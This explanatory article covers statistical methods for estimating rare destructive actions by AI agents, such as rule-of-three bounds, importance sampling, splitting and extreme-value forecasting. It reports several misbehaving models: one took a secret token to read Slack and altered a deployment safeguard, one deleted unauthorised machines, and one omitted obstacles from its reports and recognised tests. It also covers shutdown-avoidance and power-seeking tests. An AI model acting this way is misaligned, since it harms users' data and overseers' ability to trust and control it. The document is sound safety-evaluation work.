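Severity 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without approval, but also disabling monitoring, evading security controls and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI describes four of GPT-6 Astra's flagged runs, and none involved deleting data. In one, the model took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard that restricted deployment to the main branch of the code.

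The number of destructive actions among the 34 flags could therefore be anything from zero to 34. If all 34 were destructive, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate would be about 1 in 1,200. A much lower bound might be justified if OpenAI published the flags by type. The overall fall in flags could come from fewer flags for deception or data leaks, so it doesn't show that deletions fell. But GPT-6 Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, and the deletion at PocketOS began when an agent found a token in an unrelated file.

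There were no severity-4 flags in 54,218 tasks, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on their rate. At a million such tasks a day, there could be up to 55 severity-4 events a day. This bound doesn't cover the worst data losses, because the monitor assigns severity 4 only when it judges the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan, however severe the damage. An agent that carelessly deleted a production database would normally get a 3.

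A case from the GPT-5.6 card shows the distinction. An OpenAI employee authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine may have been lost. OpenAI describes this as overreach in pursuit of the user's goal and says it has never seen the model act at severity 4.

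Each flag also refers only to the final turn of a conversation whose earlier turns are fixed, while a run, as defined here, covers the whole attempt. If a job takes ten turns and each carries the same 0.063% risk, about 0.63% of jobs would contain a flagged turn. Because other models wrote the earlier turns in the replay, the simulation can't show what would happen if GPT-6 Astra created a problem in the third turn and deleted something in the eighth.

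Finally, OpenAI's staff differ from typical users. They may have better backups, stricter permissions and more experience with agents, but also more powerful credentials and more unusual jobs. OpenAI recommends using the results mainly as an additional signal about risk inside the company.

### Monitored use and the newest models

Developers can also count bad actions in real use, without replaying anything. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports concerning actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, all in pursuit of the user's task. Like severity 3, this is not a count of destroyed data. Its unit is also smaller than a run. If a completion is a single model response and a run contains 100 of them, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that up to 1% of runs contain a concerning action. The figure therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's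 0.063% per task to decide whose model is safer.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had similar results to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those with agents. The new model was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, which could make it harder for a user to notice a loss. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, which is a reason for caution about low rates, especially in provoked tests, where the situations are the most artificial.

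## Making rare events common and reweighting them

Developers get their published rates by counting bad runs, and counting becomes very expensive as the rate falls. The rate estimated from n independent runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

A relative error of 10% requires about 100 harmful runs. The expected number of harmful runs is np, so in the running example, where p is 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million runs. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, *SCARCE* (2026) gives a figure of around ten million samples. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 takes only 30,000 clean runs, but they don't show how far below the bound the true rate is.

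Statisticians in engineering and finance have long estimated small probabilities by making the rare event common and then correcting for the change. Since 2024 several groups have adapted these methods to language models.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from an altered version of the agent that is more likely to produce the event. Let f(y) be the probability that the original agent produces a particular run y, and g(y) the probability that the altered version does. The original agent's harm rate is the sum of f(y) over all destructive runs, and multiplying and dividing by g(y) leaves it unchanged:

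p = sum of f(y) = sum of g(y) × [f(y)/g(y)], over all destructive runs y

The last expression is an average over runs of the altered version, in which a destructive run scores its weight, f(y)/g(y), and any other run scores 0. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain destructive run, that run's weight is 1/1,000. The tester adds up the weights of the destructive runs and divides by n. The expected result is exactly p, provided the altered version can produce every destructive run that the original can.

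Suppose the altered version destroys data in 10% of runs, compared with 0.01% for the ordinary version, and every destructive run has the same weight. That weight must be 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. After n altered runs, the relative error of the estimate is √(0.9/(0.1 × n)), or 3/√n. This is 10% at n = 900, so 900 altered runs estimate the ordinary rate as precisely as a million ordinary runs.

Real weights are unequal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If r is the share of altered runs that are destructive, and V is the variance of those runs' weights divided by their squared mean, then

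relative error = √((1 − r + V)/(rn))

With r = 10%, reaching a relative error of 10% takes 900 runs if V = 0, 1,900 if V = 1 and about 101,000 if V = 100. The ideal altered version would produce only destructive runs, in the same relative proportions as the original agent does. A single run would then give p exactly, but building this version requires already knowing p.

### When the altered version misses a route

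Suppose an agent destroys data in two ways, and the altered version makes only one of them common:

| Route to data loss | Original agent | Altered version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types the wrong path | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.0001 |
| Deletes a volume to clear an error | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |

The true harm rate is 1 in 10,000. A test of 900 altered runs has a 99% chance of containing no volume deletion. Such a test will show about 90 wrong paths, all with the same small weight, and give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low, with an apparent relative error of 10%. In the other 1% of tests, a single volume deletion adds 9/900 to the estimate, which makes it about 100 times too high.

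The method is still unbiased, since occasional huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates. But a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate that looks precise. Checking how uneven the weights are doesn't help, because 90 equal weights look perfect. Yang and colleagues point out that a tester can't use the observed weights to establish that the altered version covers the routes nobody has observed.

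*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) draws some of its samples from the original distribution, a standard safeguard that limits overestimates more than it prevents underestimates. If a tenth of the samples come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. In the example, this would cut the weight of a volume deletion from 9 to 5, but 900 runs would still miss that route 98% of the time.

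### Harmful answers from small open models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure how often five open models give harmful answers. They first sampled directly to show how much a single answer per query can miss. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and used a language model to judge the answers.

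| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer at temperature zero | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could account for some of the increase, since false flags accumulate over 10,000 answers. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge wrongly flags at most about 1 in 50,000 of that model's answers, but the rate may be higher for other models.

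Angell and colleagues then drew answers from versions of the models that were more likely to produce harmful answers, and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples more when the behaviour was rarer.

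The check is weakest for the smallest probabilities. Each reference value came from 10,000 direct samples of a query. When the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, those samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference value has a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also left out queries whose direct samples contained no harmful answer.

Because these estimates need fewer samples, it became practical to test how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Phi-4, the most harmful of the 25 rewordings raised it from about 1 in a million to 19%. The 1-in-a-million figure is far too small for their direct samples to confirm, and the estimate would also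 be tiny if it had missed a route to harm. Even so, a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to other wordings, so a tester still needs many scenarios. Angell and colleagues used the estimates from many queries to forecast the worst case among new ones.

### Building the altered version in rounds

Angell and colleagues needed examples of harmful answers to build their altered versions of the model, and harmful samples to choose between those versions. A tester may have neither for a one-in-a-billion event, so Yang and colleagues build the altered version in rounds. In each round they sample from the current version and adjust it to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. They strengthen the penalty when the weights become too uneven and relax it when they are even. After the last round they freeze the version, draw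 fresh samples and reweight them.

Early on, no sample contains the event, so the adjustments are based on a related signal. If the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then sends a destructive command, the signal could be that the agent sends such a command, with or without the permissions. A signal that also covers harmless runs wastes some samples, but missing some routes to the event is worse because it leads to the confident underestimate.

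Most of the tests used an event unrelated to safety, the appearance of a particular token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues chose it because they could calculate its true probability. At every step, a model assigns a probability to the token even if it draws another one, so every ordinary sample provides some information about the event. They used these probabilities to calculate reference values with a relative error of about 1%, even for events with a probability near one in a billion.

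They tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. They considered a method accurate enough if 95% of its repeated estimates were within a factor of ten of the true probability. For an event with probability p, direct sampling meets this standard with about 3/p samples, as in the rule of three, because seeing the event once is enough. For tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in 50-token texts from GPT-2, direct sampling needed about 92 million samples and the new method about 1,100. Including the computing needed to build the altered version, the new method used about 1/950 as much computing as direct sampling.

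The savings were much smaller for events that required three words in a ten-token text, and commoner events became more expensive to measure:

| Event (GPT-2 Small) | Probability | Direct samples | Reweighted samples | Direct cost ÷ new method's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| "the", "was", "people", in that order | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
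| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

Allowing any order gives the event more ways to occur, which makes it harder to keep the weights even. The larger model also needed more samples: for single tokens in ten-token texts, Gemma-2 needed about 1,400 and GPT-2 about 350.

A factor of ten is also a loose standard, since a tester could estimate the running example's 100 daily losses as anything from 10 to 1,000 and still meet it. That accuracy may be enough to decide whether a risk deserves attention, but not to plan a recovery team. The method's advantage in sample efficiency shrank when Yang and colleagues required more accuracy.

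Yang and colleagues also compared it with the approach in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which biases the sampling of whole texts towards rare outputs without building an altered model. That approach worked for moderately rare events but found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They think this is because it relies on small changes to existing texts, which seldom lead from one route to a very different one.

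### Splitting

Splitting methods don't change the model and put more effort into partial runs that seem to be heading towards the event. Suppose an agent must pass four stages before it deletes a database, such as finding a powerful access token and deciding to use it. If a tenth of the runs that reach each stage pass it, the harm rate is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000.

A tester starts 3,600 runs, saves the roughly 360 that pass the first stage, and starts 3,600 continuations from those saved states. Repeating this for the remaining stages brings the total to 14,400 partial runs, and multiplying the four observed pass rates gives the estimate. Its relative error is about √(4 × 9/3,600), or 10%. Direct sampling would need a million complete runs to reach the same error. This calculation treats the continuations as independent, but those that share a saved state may not be, so the real error could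 be larger.

Language models rarely offer such clear stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that pauses a set of partial outputs at regular intervals, sorts them into groups, and gives every group about the same number of continuations. For example, 100 partial outputs might each start with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, 98 look ordinary and two look promising. The method copies and discards outputs until each group has 50. The ordinary ones share a total weight of 0.98, so each has 0.0196, and the promising ones share 0.02, so each has 0.0004. If five promising outputs end in the event and no ordinary ones do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

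Because the original model writes all the text and the total weight of each group stays the same, the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, but bad groups make it less precise. In a test with TinyStories-33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, the rare event was a toxic story, which had a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The method was up to 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling when groups were based on the model's internal state early in the story and on a toxicity score later. It was 0.38 times as efficient with the toxicity score alone, and 0.18 times with random groups.

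With a budget of 14,336 samples, even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability being estimated (1.24 in 100,000). Liu and colleagues report that the average of 40 such estimates was within a few percent of the reference value. But the reference value had a relative error of roughly 28%, because it came from about a million direct samples that contained only about 13 toxic stories.

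They also tried three kinds of harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. The average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the reference, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. These harmful answers had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so direct sampling could also find several with the same budget.

Splitting has a practical advantage if the definition of harm changes after the test. An altered version built for one event may almost never produce the outputs that a wider definition adds. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their samples, the estimates from Angell and colleagues' method were up to 58% too low, while those from the best groupings were off by no more than about 3%. A developer who later decides to count losses as destructive even if a backup can repair them could therefore reuse the runs from a splitting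 test.

### Rare inputs instead of rare outputs

The methods above fix the input and estimate how often the model's sampling leads to the event, so they measure p_i for one scenario. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the opposite case, in which the model always outputs its most probable token and the randomness comes from inputs drawn from a specified distribution. An agent's overall harm rate depends on both sources of randomness.

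The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of random input, and events with probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each event was the model outputting a particular next token. The true probabilities came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, while each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

Wu and Hilton tried two approaches. Importance sampling over inputs searches for inputs that make the target token likely. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often values from that distribution would produce the target token, which doesn't require finding an input that produces it. One version splits each set of internal values into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about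 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches were more accurate than direct sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two overall.

The ranking depends on how one scores errors. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Penalizing low estimates more heavily seems reasonable for destructive actions, where a falsely low rate is usually the more dangerous mistake. But the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero because its search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

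Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this with a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They used it to compare Wu and Hilton's methods with their own splitting method, which works on the model's internal values. The splitting method was more accurate in most comparisons when both kinds of error counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation method that combines the two parts scored better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release an agent might therefore prefer the extrapolation method, even though it is usually less accurate when both kinds of error count about equally.

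Both methods that work on internal values depend on assumptions about how those values are distributed, and they may generate some values that no real input would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification that a model is safe.

### What changes for agents

The probability of an agent's whole run is the product of the probabilities of all the model's actions and all the results from the environment, such as command output or a user's reply. If the altered agent works in the same environment, each result has the same probability, given what came before, in both f(y) and g(y). These terms cancel:

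weight = product over all actions of (original agent's probability of the action ÷ altered agent's probability of the action)

So the tester doesn't need to know how often a server times out. Angell and colleagues give the same formula for conversations with a simulated user, where the probabilities of the user's replies cancel in the same way. If the tester also makes timeouts more common, the weight must include the change in their probability.

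Length is a bigger problem, because an action's weight is the product of the weights of all its tokens. Suppose the two agents' probabilities are so close that a single token's weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.1. Its average square is then 1.01, and if the tokens are independent, the average square for T tokens is 1.01^T. The effective number of samples is roughly n divided by 1.01^T. The divisor is 1.6 for a 50-token text, but about 21,000 for a 1,000-token run. Agents often write many thousands of tokens, and the weights have to include any reasoning the model writes before it acts.

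The tester could limit the problem by using the altered agent for only a few decisions, such as whether to run a command, because every token drawn from the original agent has a weight of 1. But the tester would have to know which decisions matter, and leaving some out could again cause the test to miss a way the agent could do harm.

Importance sampling over outputs also requires the token probabilities of both versions. The developer of a closed model can calculate these, but an outside tester may not have access to them. Angell and colleagues' method also requires the model's weights. Splitting requires neither the probabilities nor the weights if the tester groups partial runs by what the agent has visibly done, such as opening a credentials file. But it requires saving and copying the whole environment mid-run, which is easier with a test database than with a live service.

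None of the 2026 studies described here tested its method on an agent that uses tools. Yang and colleagues open with an agent that deletes a production database, but they studied texts of at most 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues used single answers from models that don't reason before answering, and Parulekar and Liu estimated the probability of one token. The thousandfold savings on tiny models are therefore weak evidence about what a developer would save on a coding agent.

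### Reweighting the starting conditions

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested two agents that were not language models, one driving a simulated car and the other keeping a simulated humanoid on its feet. They left the agents unaltered and changed how often each starting condition came up, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose.

To find the dangerous conditions, Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict failure from the starting condition. The finished humanoid agent typically fell in only 1 of 110,000 episodes, which gave the model very few examples to learn from, so they used data from earlier in training, when the agents fell more often. They then drew starting conditions at random and kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure rate. Rejecting a condition takes almost no compute because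 the agent doesn't have to run. Dividing each observed failure by the same square root and multiplying by the average chance of keeping a condition gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

By the same reasoning as Neyman allocation, the number of runs for each condition is proportional to the square root of its failure probability, so a condition that is 100 times as likely to fail gets ten times as many runs.

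| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing (median agent) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, using the predictor (median agent) | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, using the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor cut the number of trials needed to find a humanoid failure by a factor of thousands, but the number needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34, because an estimate has to cover all the ways of failing. The estimates were still useful for choosing between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent by random testing, 36 never failed, so they couldn't rank those 36. Using the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as random testing would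 have picked on average.

For language-model agents, this approach works with closed models and long runs because the weights depend only on how common each scenario is. In the earlier example, an agent destroys data in 8% of runs when a powerful access token is within reach, which happens in 1 of 1,000 ordinary runs. With a thousand test runs that include such a token, a tester could estimate how often this hazard leads to destroyed data in ordinary use, with a relative error of about 11%. Direct sampling would take about 1.1 million runs for the same precision. The tester still has to know how common such scenarios are.

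A developer could use an earlier model's failures to predict which scenarios are risky and run those more often, much as Uesato and colleagues did with weaker agents. This relies on the new model failing in similar situations. If it fails in a scenario that was predicted to be safe, the tester will rarely run that scenario and will probably underestimate the harm rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running a direct test of equal size, and using its result if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs, but if harm is so rare that the direct test finds no failures, the estimate still depends on the predictions.

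## Forecasting from the highest rates seen in testing

Reweighting and splitting estimate the harm rate of a scenario that the tester already has. A deployed agent will also meet untested scenarios, and some may be far more dangerous than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), researchers at Anthropic try to predict how dangerous the worst of these will be. Each query to a model has its own probability of producing a given bad behaviour, just as each scenario has its own harm rate p_i. The highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If it grows in a regular pattern, testers can use the results of 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 100,000.

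The method uses each scenario's probability of a bad output instead of counting bad outputs. Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 scenarios has a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. Running each scenario once would almost certainly show no harm, but the 1,000 harm rates would still show how quickly the rates rise towards the most dangerous scenario.

### Fitting and extending the line

The forecast takes five steps:

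1. Estimate the probability p_i for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so extending a line of scores can't produce a probability above 1.
3. Rank the scores. The share S of all queries that score at least as high as the i-th highest is roughly i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
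5. For a deployment of n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

For example, suppose a developer measures the harm rates of 1,000 scenarios. The highest is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the rates between them lie on the same line. The scores for the highest and tenth highest rates are −2.22 and −2.63, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. A shortcut gives the same forecasts, because on such a line every tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of the rate by the same factor. Here the exponent is −6 for the tenth highest rate and −4 for the highest, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast rates are therefore 10^−2.67 for n = 10,000, 10^−1.78 for n = 100,000 and 10^−1.19 for n = 1 million.

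| Scenarios met | Highest harm rate | Chance of at least one harmful run, with one run per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 74% |

### The worst rate, the average and the total

The last two columns of the table show different measures of risk. Anthropic calls the highest rate among n queries the worst-query risk. It matters most to a user whose nightly job happens to be the worst scenario. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each query is sampled once, and it matters more to the operator of a fleet. The same line also gives the share of queries above a chosen rate. In the example, about 1 scenario in 51,000 has a harm rate above 1%.

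None of these is the average harm rate. If the line describes all the scenarios, the average is about 1 in 750,000, while the worst of 100,000 scenarios has a rate more than 10,000 times as high. The expected loss can therefore be small even when the worst rate is high.

The line can also correct an average that looks too low. In the example, the 1,000 measured rates average about 1 in 6 million, roughly an eighth of the average calculated from the line. Most of the harm comes from scenarios rarer than 1 in 1,000, which a test of this size usually misses.

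### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. If one repeatedly takes the highest of many independent draws, then for a wide range of distributions that maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches one of three patterns. Very heavy tails lead to the Fréchet distribution, and many distributions with a fixed upper limit lead to the Weibull. Tails that thin out roughly exponentially lead to the Gumbel, for which

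S = 1 − e^(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

when ψ is large. The constants μ and β set the location and scale. Taking logarithms gives ln S ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β, which is a straight line. Every further step of the same size in the score removes the same fraction of the remaining queries.

Anthropic expects a Gumbel by analogy with language model training, in which the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute used. Choosing the best of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p, which has the same form as the loss, might fall in the same way as n grows.

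The theorem doesn't guarantee the straight tail that the forecast assumes. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the tail of a normal distribution is curved on this plot, even though its maxima approach a Gumbel distribution. The curvature matters less as the test grows, but it may still matter in a test of practical size. They also calculate that, even when the tail is perfectly straight, a line through ten points, extended a hundredfold, is too high on average. It forecasts the score one should expect from the worst of 4.6 times as many queries. This may help explain why Anthropic's forecasts were more often too high than too low.

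### Behaviours tested and accuracy

Anthropic first tested the method on misuse. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, and the researchers forecast how likely several Claude models were to answer with a particular harmful sentence. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared its forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many. To forecast the aggregate risk, they extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, reusing queries to reach the largest sizes.

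The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln p. The many ordinary queries therefore determined the shape of the tail.

They then tested misaligned actions by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer two-choice questions under each of about 100,000 system prompts, which a model had written for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Of the questions, 41 were about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about the model copying itself or important information elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or write new ones that reshape how the agency governs. The forecast was for the system prompt most likely to produce the misaligned choice.

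The table converts the average errors, which the researchers measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors:

| Forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest rate | 47 times | 235 times |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 19 times | 330 times |
| Misaligned choice: highest rate | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
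| Misaligned choice: share of prompts above 50% | 11 times | 12,500 times |

A few very bad forecasts raise the average error to a factor of 47. For misuse, 72% of forecasts of the highest rate were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% for extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000. The line gave too low a rate in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal.

The error for misaligned choices is small partly because, in many tests, some system prompt had already made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which left little room for the rate to rise. Without those cases, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the log-normal method. When the researchers averaged over random sets of ten questions, neither method was clearly better. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it has tools and a task.

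The single harmful sentence stands in for a much larger set of harmful answers. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Forecasts of the highest rate were again typically off by a factor of about 1.5. When the highest rate was below one half in the test but above one half in the larger set, the forecast was also above one half 75% of the time.

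Applying this to destructive actions would take far more compute. Computing the probability of a fixed sentence takes one pass through the model, but an agent can destroy data through many different sequences of actions. In the worked example, measuring the highest harm rate to within about 10% by direct sampling would take a million runs of that one scenario, and measuring the tenth highest would take 100 million. Anthropic suggests stopping early on queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten and using importance sampling for the rest.

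### Predicting unseen queries without a line

Angell and colleagues used their reweighted estimates in place of the fixed sentence, so their forecasts cover any answer that the judge considers harmful. Let F be the share of tested queries whose estimated rate is at or below some threshold. If new queries come from the same distribution, then

chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds the threshold = 1 − F^n

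For instance, if 1% of the tested queries exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will.

To test this, they took the 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, estimated rates for a random 30%, and predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were close at several thresholds. They present the calculation as part of extreme value theory, but it uses the measured distribution directly, without the Gumbel or the other limiting patterns. It therefore can't predict rates above the highest one in the test. If no tested query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the predicted chance is zero for any n.

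The unseen queries were also closely related to the tested ones. With 25 rewordings of each request, there is about a 96% chance that all 309 requests contributed at least one rewording to the tested group. The experiment supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests, but not about new kinds of request. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in Anthropic's method, which would allow forecasts beyond the highest tested rate but requires assuming a straight tail.

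### Power laws in repeated attempts

Another regularity appears when the queries stay the same and the number of attempts grows. For one query, the chance that k independent attempts all fail falls exponentially. Yet earlier studies of mathematics problems and jailbreaks had found that the average over many queries falls only as a power of k, roughly a × k^(−b). (They plotted the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly the same as the average chance of never succeeding once that chance is small.)

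Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. The queries still without a success after k attempts are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k, as with the beta distribution used earlier to extrapolate all-of-k safety. If the density of rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share of queries with rates below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b). They prove that this shape near zero produces the power law and, under mild conditions, that no other shape does.

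Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential decline for individual queries, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. Under jailbreak attempts, one model, Llama 3 8B, had an average chance of resisting that fell faster than a power law. Every prompt broke that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no prompts with success rates close to zero to slow the decline.

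For destructive actions, a "success" is a harmful run, so the average chance of never succeeding is all-of-k safety. The beta distribution is a special case, with b = α. The power law and Anthropic's line describe opposite ends of the distribution, so a developer can't infer one from the other. The power law predicts how many scenarios will stay free of harm as users repeat them, which depends on the safest scenarios. Anthropic's line uses the most dangerous scenarios to predict how bad the worst will be as users bring new ones.

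Schaeffer and colleagues also forecast the exponent b by fitting a distribution to the individual rates instead of a line to the averages. On artificial data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error about tenfold, or reached the same error with 100 to 10,000 times less computing. As with the beta curve, forecasts for much larger k still depend on how the chosen distribution spreads the rates too low to measure.

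### When the dangerous situation is missing from the sample

Anthropic's line has the same weakness at the other end, because it holds only if untested scenarios continue the pattern of the tested ones. Suppose that 1 scenario in 10,000 combines a powerful access token with an interface that deletes data without confirmation, as at PocketOS, and that the agent destroys data in 30% of runs of such scenarios, while all other scenarios follow the worked example.

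A test of 1,000 scenarios has a 90% chance of containing no such combination. If it contains none, the ten highest rates lie on the same line as before, and the developer forecasts a highest rate of 1.7% among 100,000 scenarios. But about ten of those 100,000 will have a rate of 30%. If each scenario is run once, the developer expects 0.13 harmful runs, while the true expected number is 3.1.

The forecast is also inaccurate if the test happens to include one of these scenarios. A single rate of 30% above nine tiny ones tilts the fitted line so far that the forecast jumps from 1.7% to 99%. The developer is therefore either falsely reassured or greatly alarmed, depending on luck.

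Schwarzer and Niekum give the general formula. If a fraction ε of scenarios is of the dangerous kind,

chance that the test has none and the deployment has some = (1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

They built this situation into a simple grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal and about 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. With 96 layouts in the test and 1,920 in deployment, the formula gives about an 82% chance that trap-heavy layouts appear only in deployment. They argue that no better way of drawing the line would solve the problem if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

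Forecasts can also be wrong on naturally occurring inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 prompts in the test, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend by model size. Tests this small are a hard case for the method, and forecasts from larger tests don't always err in the same direction. For one model and a similar set of prompts, forecasts for ten times as many prompts as were tested were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000.

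Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecast, by fine-tuning it so that a line fitted to a small sample predicts the highest scores in a larger one, while discouraging changes that would make the model riskier. In the grid world, this reduced the squared forecast error on new layouts by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training for higher reward did. But the training data included layouts with traps, and a developer who doesn't know a hazard exists can't make sure the training data include it.

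A developer can partly check the method by fitting the line to 100 of the 1,000 tested scenarios and predicting the highest rate among the other 900. If the prediction is far off, the developer has good reason to distrust the longer forecast. An accurate prediction shows that the tail is fairly regular within the test, but it can't reveal a hazard that is missing from all 1,000 scenarios. For hazards the developer already knows about, such as exposed access tokens, the reweighted tests described earlier are safer.

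## What can make a measured rate wrong

The bounds and forecasts described so far allow for chance in which scenarios and outcomes a test produces. They also depend on the grader labeling every run correctly and on the agent behaving in the test as it would in use. If either assumption fails, more runs make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

### False alarms and rare harm

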